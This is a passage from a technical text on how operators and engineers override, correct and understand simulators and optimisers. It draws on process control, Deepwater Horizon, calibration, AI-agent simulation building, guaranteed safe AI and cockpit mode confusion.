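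Other overrides can also have surprising effects. If an operator removes some quantities from a large controller, the controller re-optimises with the rest and may make unexpected moves. Forbes and colleagues therefore see advantages in several smaller controllers, which operators can switch off separately. If narrowed limits conflict, many commercial controllers drop the limit with the lowest priority and solve the problem again, so they may ignore the operator's new limit.

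Better displays can help operators find the limit that is causing a controller's move. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed operators' tasks and found that the usual displays, which spread tables of numbers over several pages, did not support their work well. They designed a replacement to help people monitor, understand and adjust the controller. According to Elnawawi and colleagues' industry contacts, plants adopted it less widely than expected, and many commercial products still have the problems it addressed.

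Newer displays use the fact that, in these optimisers, the number of settings free to move equals the number of controlled quantities held at a limit. In the compressor example, temperature is already at its maximum, so only the feed rate is free to move, and the compressor load is the only controlled quantity at its limit. The useful explanation is that the feed rate is holding the compressor load at 2 units. Raising the temperature by 1°F would reduce feed by 1%, and relaxing the compressor limit by one unit would allow 1% more feed.

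An ordinary table of effects doesn't show any of this, because it lists how each setting affects each controlled quantity but leaves out the limits. Engineers combine the two using a calculation called partial pivoting. Elnawawi and colleagues built interactive displays around it that mark the active limits and let an engineer reorder the table and hide irrelevant variables. They also describe a 2011 patent for software that works out which limits an operator should relax.

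They demonstrated their displays on industrial examples, but this does not show that operators make better overrides with them. In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control and Human Operators*, Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) wrote that few studies had measured the difficulties operators have with model predictive controllers, and proposed a simulated chemical plant for such experiments. The accounts of operators switching controllers off come mainly from practitioners' experience, so they show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs.

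### The centralizers at Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, and the explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. A few days earlier, BP's engineers had decided to use fewer parts than a cementing simulation called for. The contractor Halliburton's OptiCem, which ran the simulation, was not a learned simulator, but the engineers had to choose between its advice and their own judgement, as users of learned simulators do.

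The crew had to pump cement into the narrow gap between a steel pipe and the surrounding rock to keep oil and gas out of the well. Devices called centralizers hold such a pipe in the middle of the hole. If the pipe rests against one side, the cement may leave channels of drilling mud that gas can flow through.

The simulations are described in a 2011 report by the chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, and in the report of a joint federal investigation, available from the offshore safety regulator, BSEE.

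| Run | Assumption | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Well-centred pipe, ideal hole | No significant channels |
| 15 April | 6 centralizers | Channels |
| 15 April | 10 centralizers | Fewer channels, moderate potential for gas flow |
| 15 April | 21 centralizers | Few or no channels, minor potential for gas flow |
| 18 April | 7 centralizers | Channels, severe potential for gas flow |

BP had six centralizers on the rig. After the runs on 15 April, the engineering team leader, Gregg Walz, had 15 more flown out and wrote of the need for "honoring the model". Morel (2010), a BP engineer on the rig who didn't know about the order, emailed that it was too late to get more and added "hopefully the pipe stays centralized due to gravity". His colleague Brett Cocales pointed out the next day that even a straight pipe in a straight hole will not centre itself.

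The new centralizers were held in place by separate collars. John Guide, who led the wells team, feared that the collars would come off and the pipe would get stuck partway down. BP had recently had problems with this design. He also noted that fitting the new centralizers would take 10 hours. He went back to using six, and Walz agreed.

The decision might have made little difference to the outcome. The U.S. District Court (2014) found that using six centralizers did not cause the cement to fail, because most of the cement had left the pipe through a break near the bottom and never reached the right place. The joint investigation found no evidence that the decision caused the blowout. The National Commission's chief counsel, writing earlier, thought such a break was unlikely and could not determine why the cement failed, but concluded that using six centralizers had increased the risk. In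 May 2010, Halliburton compared six with 21 centralizers in another simulator, still in development, and found little difference. The Justice Department (2013) reports that a manager was told to destroy the results and did so.

The engineers' decision has to be judged on what they knew and could have checked, not on whether the well blew out. Guide's concern about stuck pipe was a serious engineering reason to reject the extra centralizers. Halliburton's records also showed 53 earlier jobs, over about five years, with a severe predicted potential for gas flow, and the joint investigation notes that crews had completed such jobs successfully. So there was a reasonable case for using six centralizers. BP's mistakes were in how it compared the risks and what it did after choosing.

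BP treated the simulator inconsistently. It relied almost entirely on the 14 April run to conclude that it could cement its preferred pipe design, although the engineers knew the data were incomplete. It then disregarded the 18 April run, which gave unwelcome results. The inputs for that run specified seven evenly spaced centralizers, when BP used six at irregular intervals, and gave the wrong pressure for the oil-bearing rock. But nobody at BP questioned those inputs before the blowout, so the errors can't have been the reason for ignoring the result. Engineers should hold a simulator's inputs to the same standard whether or not they welcome the result.

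The engineers could also have compared the two risks much more carefully. They didn't ask Halliburton to simulate six centralizers in their actual positions, even though its engineer had run several cases in one afternoon and evening. They didn't ask the supplier's technician, who had flown to the rig with the parts, how likely the collars were to come loose. Nobody discussed pausing the job to get the right type of centralizer. BP had created much of the time pressure by not asking the supplier for centralizers until 31 March. The supplier could still have made more in time, but BP didn't order them.

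The people who would deal with the consequences also needed to know about the change. BP did not tell Halliburton, whose engineer learned of it indirectly. He ran the 18 April simulation on his own initiative and sent the results after the crew had started lowering the pipe. Transocean, which operated the rig, never learned that Halliburton had recommended more than six.

The clearest sign that this was a convenient override is what happened to the check it depended on. Cocales supported Guide's choice by writing, "I would rather have to squeeze than get stuck". A squeeze is a repair in which the crew pumps in more cement. This reasoning held only if BP would find out that the first cement job had failed, because otherwise nobody would order a repair. A cement bond log, which uses sound to examine the cement, could have shown whether the job had failed, and a team was on the rig ready to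 run one.

The crew had another reason to want that test. Before the cementing, mud flowed through the pipe at a pressure of about 350 to 390 psi, while a model had predicted 570. BP attributed the difference to wrong predictions or a faulty gauge, and Guide gave the order to pump cement before anyone had established the cause. BP later argued that the predictions had been wrong, but the court thought a break in the pipe explained the low pressure better.

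On the morning of 20 April, BP sent the logging team home. Its written plan called for a log only if fluid was lost into the rock during cementing, and the crew had seen no loss. But a lack of losses shows only that the cement stayed out of the rock, not whether it reached the right place. Guide asked on a call with the contractors whether to run the log, and nobody said they should.

The court found that the log would have shown that the cement was in the wrong place, and that skipping the log was a substantial cause of the blowout. Walz estimated that it would have taken 10 to 12 hours and cost roughly half a million dollars, though the logging company's cost estimate was under $200,000. The court concluded that BP had skipped the log mainly to save time and money.

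## Correcting the simulator, and building simulators people can read

An override changes one decision, or a series of decisions if it is a temporary limit. A refinement is a lasting change to the simulator, its constraints or its objective, made because a person found an error in one of them. It alters all later advice, so it does more good than an override if it is right and more harm if it is wrong.

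### Recalibration and the discrepancy term

Many physics-based simulators contain numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as how easily heat passes through a fouled pipe wall. Calibration means choosing these numbers so that the output matches measurements. Often no choice matches well because the equations leave something out. An engineer who ignores this will end up distorting the numbers to compensate for the omission.

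Kennedy and O'Hara (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, added an explicit term for the simulator's own error. In their formula, a measurement z made under conditions x is

z = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + e,

where η is the simulator's output, θ stands for the unknown numbers, ρ is a scale factor and e is measurement error. The remaining term, δ, is the *discrepancy*, the part of reality that the simulator misses even with the best θ. Kennedy and O'Hara modelled both η and δ as Gaussian processes, so the method also estimates how uncertain each one is.

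Suppose, with invented numbers and ρ fixed at 1, that a simulator predicts θ kilowatts of power for each ton of cooling. The plant's records cover loads from 200 to 600 tons, and the chiller always used 0.66 kW per ton. An engineer can set θ to 0.66 and leave the discrepancy at zero, or set θ to 0.60 and let the discrepancy be 0.06x, where x is the load in tons. Both versions fit the records perfectly, so the engineer can choose between them only on prior beliefs. A Gaussian-process discrepancy normally fades back to zero well beyond the records, so at a load of 1,000 tons the first version predicts 660 kW and the second 600 kW.

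A discrepancy term can also hide a missing mechanism. Suppose the manufacturer's figure of 0.60 is right for a clean machine, and scale in the condenser causes the discrepancy. The engineer who chose θ = 0.60 then gets good predictions even though the chiller needs cleaning. Once a crew removes the scale, the corrected simulator will overestimate power by 10%. A large discrepancy, or one that grows from month to month, is therefore a reason to look for a cause.

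The chiller plant's neural networks have no parameter θ with a physical meaning, so a team can only retrain them or add a correction to their output. A correction that depends only on the weather and the load adds the same amount to every candidate's predicted power, so it doesn't change which candidate is predicted to use the least. The same kind of correction to a predicted temperature can still change which candidates pass the limits.

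### New runs, new limits and edited code

Another way to improve a simulator is to collect data where its predictions are least certain. In *active learning*, a program chooses the next case to run or measure by estimating which one would add most to what the model has learned. In the earlier Gaussian-process example, the standard deviation was 14 kW at a point 2°F from the only test and 30 kW at a point 8°F from it, so a program that looked only for the largest uncertainty would choose the point 8°F away.

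That simple rule can waste runs. A setting predicted to use 700 kW, give or take 40, is very uncertain, but it will almost certainly use more power than one predicted to use 535 kW, give or take 10, so testing it won't change any decision. It makes more sense to test uncertain settings that might use the least power, which is roughly what the chiller program did in its 5% of experimental decisions. A designer can run such tests on a solver at no risk, but in a plant each test is a real action, and somebody has to decide which ones are acceptable. Active learning also relies on the uncertainty estimate, so it may never test a region where all the networks make the same mistake.

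Sometimes the simulator's predictions are accurate but the limits or the objective are wrong. Suppose operators keep lowering the water limit from 45 to 44°F on hot afternoons because the top floor gets too warm. Making 44°F permanent would keep the top floor comfortable but waste power on every cool day. It would be better to limit the top-floor temperature itself, if a sensor measures it and the simulator can learn to predict it. The team can write that constraint only if it knows why the operators lowered the water limit.

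If the simulator is a program with readable equations, an engineer can edit it directly. Suppose it contains the line

`pump_power = rated_power * (flow / rated_flow)**3`

This cube law suits a closed circuit, but the condenser loop is open to the air at the cooling tower, and its pump must also lift the water to the top. If lifting accounts for 30% of the pressure the pump supplies at full flow, and the pump's efficiency stays constant, then at a fraction q of full flow the power is

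P = P₀ (0.3q + 0.7q³),

where P₀ is the power at full flow. At 80% flow, the original line predicts a saving of 49% and the corrected one 40%. For a 50 kW pump, that is 24 kW against 20. The engineer changes one line and can see which other lines use the result. Correcting the same error in a neural network would take records in which the flow varied, and the retraining could shift predictions that have nothing to do with pumps.

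### Why overrides are poor training data

Operators' overrides can be a poor source of corrections for a simulator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator refuses 100 out of 1,000 recommendations. Forty of these would have done worse than the existing settings and 60 would have done better. Of the 900 the operator accepts, 90 turn out worse. The log of refusals then contains only 40 of the 130 bad recommendations, and most of its entries are false alarms. Training the simulator to agree with these refusals would teach it to reject more good recommendations than bad ones. A team couldn't discover this from the log, because the plant never carried out the refused recommendations and nobody measured what they would have done.

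Operators can also be consistently wrong about a particular case. If the chiller team had responded to a supervisor's objection to the 47°F setpoint by permanently capping every chiller's setpoint at 45°F, the water would have been colder than necessary.

Inferring the operators' objective from their choices is harder still. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that most sources of data can't uniquely identify a person's preferences, even in unlimited quantity. An operator who always refuses very cold condenser water may be worried about the chiller, want to avoid fan noise at night, or think the power prediction is wrong. Each explanation fits the refusals but calls for a different refinement.

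It helps to ask for the reason when someone overrides a recommendation, and then look for independent evidence. A designer can run the solver on the refused design. A plant team can compare operators on different shifts, or carry out a few of the refused recommendations that everyone agrees are safe. The team should also check a random sample of accepted recommendations, since most of the bad recommendations in the example had been accepted.

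### What to test and record before a change goes live

Suppose a team has corrected how its simulator handles free cooling. Before the new version controls anything, the team can:

1. run the old and new versions on the same held-out records and unit tests;
2. turn the case that prompted the correction into a new test, so that later retraining can't quietly bring the fault back;
3. replay past decisions with both versions and look at which recommendations change;
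4. run the new version beside the old one for a few weeks without connecting it to the equipment.

The replay takes little effort and catches many mistakes. If a correction to free cooling changes the advice for July afternoons, the team has altered something it didn't mean to. But a replay can't show that the new advice is better, because the plant never followed it.

The record of the change should state what was wrong, what evidence supports the correction, who approved it, which tests the new version passed and what would justify undoing it. The team should keep the old version ready to run. It should also tell the operators about the change, because otherwise the simulator will behave differently from what they have learned to expect.

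*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that keeps unusually thorough records of this kind. Its AI agents build simulations in Abaqus, a conventional solver for stresses, heat and vibrations. An agent writes a script for one step, such as applying a load, and runs it on a temporary copy of the model. It then checks that the script ran and that the result represents the intended physics, partly by inspecting a rendered image of the model. A step enters the main model only if it passes both checks. The agent stores every attempt with its script, check results and a diagnosis, so that it doesn't repeat a failed fix. If an engineer corrects something, the correction becomes part of the step's specification. When a repair changes earlier steps, the agent compares everything affected with its last verified state, because a repair can break parts that used to work.

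### The "engineer" in MarkovSim

*MarkovSim* reports three runs on each of six benchmark problems. In 16 of the 18 runs, the answer was within 10% of the reference value. Across these runs, the agents stopped at 134 checkpoints for an engineer's review. The engineer approved the work 107 times and corrected it 27 times. All 27 corrections concerned engineering intent, such as the direction of a load or the shape implied by a drawing, rather than the software.

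An AI agent played the engineer in this experiment. It ran Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that built the simulations, and another agent checked its decisions. The team used an agent because a human expert might know the published answers, and could not review the same problem three times without being influenced by the earlier reviews. They set up the agent to reply with either approval or a correction of intent, so the finding that every correction concerned intent follows largely from the design of the experiment. The figures are therefore weak evidence that people can supply intent and leave the rest to machines. The team acknowledges that the collaboration still needs testing with practising engineers.

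The two failed runs are more informative. In one, the agent reported a stress of the right size but the wrong sign, confusing stretching with squeezing. The error passed both of the agent's checks and the proxy's review, even though the proxy could see the scripts and result files. In the other, two steps used different units. Nobody noticed until the agent extracted the final result, and the agent damaged the model when it tried to fix the mismatch.

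Across all 18 runs, eight faults got past the checks on their own step, and the agents repaired seven of them. Two of the eight arose from conflicts between steps that were each correct on their own. A team that tests only the part of a simulator it has just changed would miss faults like these.

### Experts who explain why a simulation is wrong

To correct a simulator, people need to know both that it is wrong and why. Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026), in *WhatIf*, studied this with five emergency planners from one university, who explored a simulated evacuation of 12,278 people from a graduation ceremony. A language model chose each simulated person's destination and gave a reason, and conventional code moved them around the stadium. The planners could add police, close exits or edit announcements while the simulation ran, and could question any simulated person.

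In a scenario with a gunman, the crowd gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner recognised that this was unrealistic, questioned some of the simulated people, and concluded that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. This diagnosis is more useful to a developer than a complaint that the crowd looks wrong, because it suggests a rule to change. But nobody tested it by changing the rule and running the scenario again, and a language model's explanation of its choice may not give the real cause. Another planner noticed that the answers were very similar, which raised doubts about whether the 12,000 simulated people represented 12,000 different individuals.

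A surprising result can also mean the expert is wrong. When simulated people ignored an announcement and kept heading for an exit near a fire, one planner was frustrated at first, then asked, "If you already know where they're gonna go, why do we need the simulation?" He decided the simulation had revealed something he hadn't considered. If he had been able to correct the simulator straight away, he might have removed the most useful result of the session.

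The study had no comparison group, and three of the five planners had helped shape the system. Li and colleagues recommend giving experts a structured way to correct such simulations, but did not build one. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates part of the diagnosis for generated video. It turns a request into physical claims, such as that a ball must rebound from a wall, then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or unknown and reports the measurements behind the verdict. It found 228 of 304 flaws that people had recorded, in clips the team had also used for development. The same AI model found 222 when simply asked to look for flaws, so the main benefit is evidence that a person can check. Xu and colleagues leave it to future work to use these verdicts to correct the video generator.

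### How giving feedback changes people's impressions

Correcting a system may change how people see it, whether or not the system improves. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) tested this with image and text classifiers, which are simpler than simulators.

In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system's detections of human faces in three rounds of 30 images. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also corrected the boxes around the faces. Half of each group believed that the system was learning from their feedback, but its accuracy was fixed at 80%. On average, participants thought it had become less accurate by the third round. Those who corrected the boxes judged the change more negatively than those who didn't. Believing that the feedback was being used made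 no measurable difference.

In this experiment, corrective feedback did not lower trust or perceived accuracy by a statistically significant amount, although the researchers say in their summary that it lowered both. They base the claim about trust on their earlier study, and they reused data from that study for two of the four groups in the new analysis.

The second and third experiments used a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science, again with a constant accuracy of 80%. This time, participants thought the program was improving, including those who gave it no feedback. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that corrections feel different when they are partly a matter of opinion, such as which words in a passage matter most. That is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways, including the material and the on-screen explanations.

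People in all three experiments perceived a trend in a system that never changed, which suggests that engineers' impressions are a poor test of whether a correction worked. A better test is to compare errors before and after the correction, under similar conditions.

### The case for readable simulators

Corrections are easier when people can see what a simulator assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues include readability in their proposal for safety-critical AI, *guaranteed safe AI*, which has three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Either result is unreliable if the world model is wrong, so they argue that people should ideally be able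 to understand and audit the model.

They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if built successfully. The last column applies their scale to a chiller plant.

| Level | World model | Chiller-plant illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the design | A policy that maps sensor readings straight to settings |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The ensemble of ten networks |
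| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough weight to models experts have proposed | Many candidate sets of plant equations, with the known pump laws among the likely ones |
| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly machine-generated, that domain experts have fully audited | Plant equations that engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of physical laws | Plant equations with a proof that connects them to basic physics |
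| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Software that provably never sends a setpoint outside 40 to 52°F, whatever the plant does |

A causal model specifies which quantities directly affect which others, so people can use it to answer questions about the effects of deliberate changes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write causal models as *probabilistic programs*, code that describes how quantities depend on each other and how uncertain each relationship is. They expect this code to be fairly readable because language models learn from code that people wrote, but they see accuracy as one of the main challenges.

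### What ARIA is funding

Dalrymple took these ideas to ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where he set up a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its current director, Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, published a new version of its thesis in May 2026. It lists six capabilities that would help people work with formal models:

- *authoring*, in which people and AI write models and specifications together, moving between plain language, diagrams and formal notation;
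- *elicitation*, which helps people put their goals and assumptions into words, including knowledge they have never written down;
- *auditing*, which brings out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions;
- *scalable oversight*, which directs people's attention to the choices that most need it, in research that moves far faster than they are used to;
- *iteration*, in which teams revise models and guarantees as they learn more;
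- *run-time monitoring*, which compares incoming measurements with the model and flags anomalies.

Elicitation could have helped the chiller team most, because the plant's constraints were so hard to write down. These are still aims, and the thesis gives no results from people using such tools.

The programme has changed a good deal since its first thesis in early 2024. It had set aside £18 million for specialised machine-learning work, but ARIA cancelled that work and moved the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies its actions first. Ammann now considers timely international agreement less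 likely, so the programme concentrates on making society more resilient.

The tools were originally meant for controlling physical systems. They now also cover software and hardware, and the first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA expects faster feedback. Industrial process control is still a possible later use, but the programme ends in 2027, so plant engineers may have to wait for evidence from others.

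### Testing the argument premise by premise

The case for readable simulators depends on several premises, some better supported than others. The first is that tests alone can't establish that a simulator is right in rare conditions. Aguilar Martín's board-game models are good evidence for this, since a model that lacked an important tiebreak rule could still get a perfect score on its test.

It is less clear that people reading the code will find what the tests miss. Reading is probably better at catching a wrong equation than a missing one, because nothing in the code shows that a rule is missing. A player who noticed the missing tiebreak could have added it in a few lines. But the language models in that experiment wrote their programs from incomplete rules, so a reader who compared the programs with those rules might have found nothing wrong. The sign error in *MarkovSim* got past a reviewer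 with access to the scripts, although that is a single case and the reviewer was an AI agent.

The usual objection to readable simulators is that they predict less accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that there may be a fundamental trade-off in some cases, particularly for human behaviour. They propose describing a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting one, and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. For example, a plant model could allow the cooling load to be anything between 400 and 600 tons, without modelling what each occupant does. This keeps the model simple, but the controller must then prepare for 600 tons even when the true load is 450, which uses extra energy.

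Code-based world models can be both readable and accurate when the complete rules are available, as Aguilar Martín found with small board games. That doesn't show that code can match a neural network on a real plant, where nobody has the full rules. In design offices, though, engineers often choose between readability and speed, because they can inspect the solver's equations but the surrogate that imitates it runs faster.

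According to Ammann, AI agents can now produce more in an hour than a team of programmers once produced in months, so nobody can read all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that people don't need to, because a verifier of a few hundred lines of code can check a very long proof, which leaves people to review the specification and the assumptions. But the world model is one of those assumptions, and even the chiller plant's 83 constraints took many discussions to settle.

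Whether people can keep up with a model depends heavily on how it changes. Suppose an engineer can carefully review 200 lines of code an hour. Auditing a 10,000-line plant model would take 50 hours, which is reasonable to do once. If each day's update changed 100 lines, the daily review would take half an hour. But the engineer could not review the changes this way if an AI system rewrote the whole model every night, or if the plant used a neural network whose weights all changed with each retraining.

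**Proofs that hold only relative to the model.** Dalrymple and colleagues accept this limit as part of their definition. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had left out. One of their answers is to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a controller provably meets its specification according to the model, then it meets the specification in reality for n steps with probability at least

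(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This bound falls quickly. With ε = 0.001, the guarantee for the chiller program's 288 daily decisions is only 75%. A 99% guarantee would require the model to be wrong at no more than about one step in 29,000. ε is also hard to know. If the controller searches for favourable predictions, it tends to find the model's errors, so an engineer who measures ε on ordinary records will underestimate it.

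They also argue that any AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but such a system's internal model could be accurate and still unreadable. Their more convincing reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can challenge them. Run-time monitoring also helps, because a plant can return to its old rules if measurements start to depart from the model. However, the monitor can only detect departures in measured quantities.

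A simulator can be partly readable. Kennedy and O'Hagan's formula allows readable equations for the known physics to be combined with a learned discrepancy term for the rest. The display could then show how much of a predicted saving comes from each part. If the equations account for 12 kW of a 15 kW saving, an engineer can check most of the saving by reading them. If the discrepancy term accounts for 12 kW, most of the saving comes from the part nobody can read, and the team should test the recommendation on the plant before relying on it.

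## Operators' mental models of layered and changing simulators

A person needs some idea of what the system does and why before they can question a recommendation, override it or correct the simulator behind it. This idea is called a mental model. Operators build one from manuals, training, displays and experience, and it is always much simpler than the system.

### When a mental model is good enough

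A mental model is good enough if it predicts what matters for the operator's task, even if it leaves out the rest or gets it wrong. An operator might believe that the chiller program looks up the most similar past day and copies the settings that worked then. This is false, but it leads the operator to expect poor advice in weather the plant has never seen, which is sensible. It also leads the operator to expect only settings that somebody has tried before, which is wrong, because about one decision in 20 is a deliberate experiment. The belief is therefore good enough for deciding whether to hand control back to the old rules on the first freezing night, but not for working out why the condenser water has suddenly become much colder than usual.

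A plant can test operators' mental models of a simulator without asking them to explain neural networks. A trainer describes a situation, asks what the system will do next, and counts only the wrong answers that would change what the operator does. It is harmless to expect a setpoint of 44.2°F when the program sets 44.4°F, but it may not be harmless to fail to expect a compressor to start.

### A formal test, and two modes on one display

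In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann (2002) turned this idea into a test that a computer can run. The test compares the machine (its states and the events that move it between them), the interface (what the operator can see of those states and events), and the user model (the states and events that the manual or training describes). The analyst also specifies the task by grouping the machine's states into classes that the operator must tell apart. The display need not distinguish between states in the same class.

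The computer starts the machine and the user model in matching states, runs them side by side through every possible sequence of events, and looks for three faults:

- an *error state*, in which the user model places the machine in one class when it is really in another;
- a *restricting state*, in which the operator can trigger a change that the user model doesn't include;
- an *augmenting state*, in which the user model includes a change that the machine won't make.

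If the computer finds none of these, the interface and the user model are adequate for that task.

A hypothetical chiller controller has two modes. In mechanical cooling, the compressors run. In free cooling, the compressors are off and cold outdoor air provides the cooling through the cooling towers. The display shows "Cooling, 44°F" in both modes, and the operator has two buttons.

| Event | In mechanical cooling | In free cooling |
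|---|---|---|
| Outdoor air falls below 38°F | Switches to free cooling | No change |
| Outdoor air rises above 42°F | No change | Switches to mechanical cooling |
| Operator presses "Colder" | Water gets colder | No change |
| Operator presses "Reset" | Clears the alarm | Clears the alarm and starts the compressors |

The operator needs to know whether the compressors are running, because only the compressors can handle a sudden rise in load. But the manual describes only one mode, in which the compressors run, "Colder" cools the water and "Reset" clears alarms.

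The test starts both the machine and the user model in mechanical cooling. When the outdoor air drops below 38°F, the machine switches to free cooling. The display doesn't change, so the user model stays in mechanical cooling, which puts the pair in an error state.

If the designer now adds the mode's name to the display and a paragraph on automatic switching to the manual's text, the error state disappears, but the controller still fails the test. According to the manual, "Colder" always works, which gives an augmenting state in free cooling, and "Reset" only clears alarms, which gives a restricting state. The restricting state is worse because an operator could start a large machine by accident. The designer can fix both by greying out "Colder" in free cooling and giving the compressors their own start button. A user model with two states is then adequate, even if the controller has many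 more, such as different numbers of pumps running.

Something similar could happen at a real plant. Luo and colleagues had their program choose settings for both modes at every decision, and the plant ignored those that didn't apply. This kept the software simple. But an operator whose screen listed all 12 settings would see changes the plant would not make. The program also had to work out when to switch modes, so a switch could surprise the operator.

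The method needs a finite list of states, so it can't check a network with 62 mostly continuous inputs. It is better suited to the logic around the network. At the chiller plant, either the learned program or the old rules could be in control, the cooling could be mechanical or free, and a decision could be an experiment or the program's best estimate. That makes at most eight combinations, and an operator who mistakes one for another will misread the rest of the screen.

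### Mode confusion in cockpits

The formal test checks the model in the manual, which may differ from the operator's own. Sarter and Woods studied how well airline pilots understood their automation, which has many modes and sometimes changes mode without any action by the pilot. In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), 20 airline pilots flew a simulated flight with events chosen to reveal how well they understood the flight-management computer. They could make the system work in standard situations, but the unusual events exposed gaps in their knowledge and trouble keeping track of what the automation was doing, both of which could matter in an emergency. Good routine performance is therefore weak evidence that an operator understands a system.

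Two modes can look almost the same on a display. On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg descended much too fast and hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but they took seriously the possibility that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3°, which is roughly 800 feet a minute at approach speed, while the autopilot was in a mode where the same entry meant 3,300 feet a minute. The window showed "-3.3" in the first mode and "-33" in the second.

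This display could have passed Degani and Heymann's test, because the two readings differ. The test assumes that people notice every difference on the screen, but tired or busy people may miss a decimal point. Airbus later changed the window to show all four digits of the vertical speed.

### How a drifting sensor becomes a strange recommendation

Many recommendations come from a stack of models. Software at the bottom turns raw sensor readings into estimates, such as the cooling load. Surrogates of individual machines use those estimates to predict what each chiller or pump will do. A plant model combines these surrogates, and an optimiser uses it to search for the best settings.

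Suppose a plant's thermometer on the water returning from the building has drifted and reads 2°F too high. Water flows at 1,200 gallons a minute and leaves the plant at 44°F. The load in tons is the flow multiplied by the temperature rise in °F, divided by 24.

| Layer | With a correct sensor | With the drifting sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor estimate | Water returns at 54°F, so the load is 500 tons | Water returns at 56°F, so the load is 600 tons |
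| Chiller surrogate | One chiller can supply 550 tons, which is enough | One chiller can supply 550 tons, which is too little |
| Plant model | With one chiller, the supply water peaks at 44.4°F | With one chiller, it peaks at 46.5°F, above the 45°F limit |
| Optimiser | Keep one chiller running | Start a second chiller |

The operator sees advice to start a second chiller on a mild afternoon in a comfortable building. The upper layers all calculated correctly from their inputs, so examining the optimiser won't reveal a fault. Error bars and novelty checks won't help either if 600 tons is an ordinary load for the plant. Even a what-if query makes the advice look justified, because the plant model predicts that one chiller would break the limit.

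An independent measurement of the heat leaving through the cooling towers can reveal the fault. If the compressors draw 300 kW and the true load is 500 tons, or about 1,760 kW, the towers release 2,060 kW. At the estimated load of 600 tons, they would release 2,410 kW, which is 350 kW more than the measurement shows. To find this, an operator needs to know that the load is estimated from temperatures and that heat has to balance, but doesn't need to know how the surrogates work. A good mental model of a stack like this one covers what each layer receives from the one below and at least one way to check it.

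When a single network replaces the whole stack, it can learn to compensate for a sensor fault without anybody noticing. For example, the chiller program's 47°F setpoint allowed for a thermometer that read 2°F too high. If a technician then recalibrates the thermometer, the same setpoint produces water at 47°F, 2°F over the limit. Luo and colleagues show a jump of this kind in their own records after a recalibration. Retraining every night would correct the advice only gradually, because each day adds few new records. Operators therefore need to know that routine thermometer maintenance can make the program's advice worse for a while.

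Operators also need to know when a reading is old. When a measurement was missing for a short time, the chiller program used an earlier value. Automatic checks caught many other sensor faults, but the team found some only by watching the program's performance closely, or after the plant's own software had switched the program off.

### Displays that show purposes and balances

The useful clue to the drifting sensor was a heat balance across the whole plant, so a list of equipment and setpoints would not have helped much. *The Role of Hierarchical Knowledge Representation in Decisionmaking and System Management* (Rasmussen, 1985) describes systems at several levels, from purposes down to physical parts, an approach often called an abstraction hierarchy.

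| Level | In a chiller plant |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keep the building comfortable and use little energy |
| Abstract function | Heat and water balances across the plant |
| Generalised function | Refrigerating, pumping, releasing heat |
| Physical function | What each chiller, pump and tower can do, and is doing now |
| Physical form | Where the parts are and what condition they are in, such as scale inside a condenser |

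Operators can go up a level to see why something is there, or down a level to see how the plant achieves it. An operator who notices that the heat balance is wrong can go down through the functions to the individual machines and sensors without checking every sensor.

*Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) bases a method of designing displays on this hierarchy. The designer identifies the constraints on the process, such as conservation of energy, and draws them so that operators can see violations. For the chiller plant, one bar could show the heat from the building stacked on the compressors' power, beside a bar showing the heat released by the towers. The bars would be the same height in steady operation, but with the drifting sensor, one would be 17% taller than the other.

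Vicente and his colleagues tested the method on a small simulated plant that heated water in two reservoirs to meet changing demand for it. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Ecological Interface Design on Skill Acquisition* (Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente, 1996), six people ran this plant regularly for about six months. Half used a display of the equipment and its settings. The other half used an ecological display, which also showed the mass and energy balances. In normal operation, the two groups took about the same time on average, but the group without the balances was less consistent. Even after months of practice, its members occasionally took about twice as long as usual.

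In companion papers from the same experiment, the group with the ecological display diagnosed faults better. Participants who thought about what the display showed them came to know the process well, but others could follow the display's surface patterns without learning much, and then perform poorly when something unusual happened.

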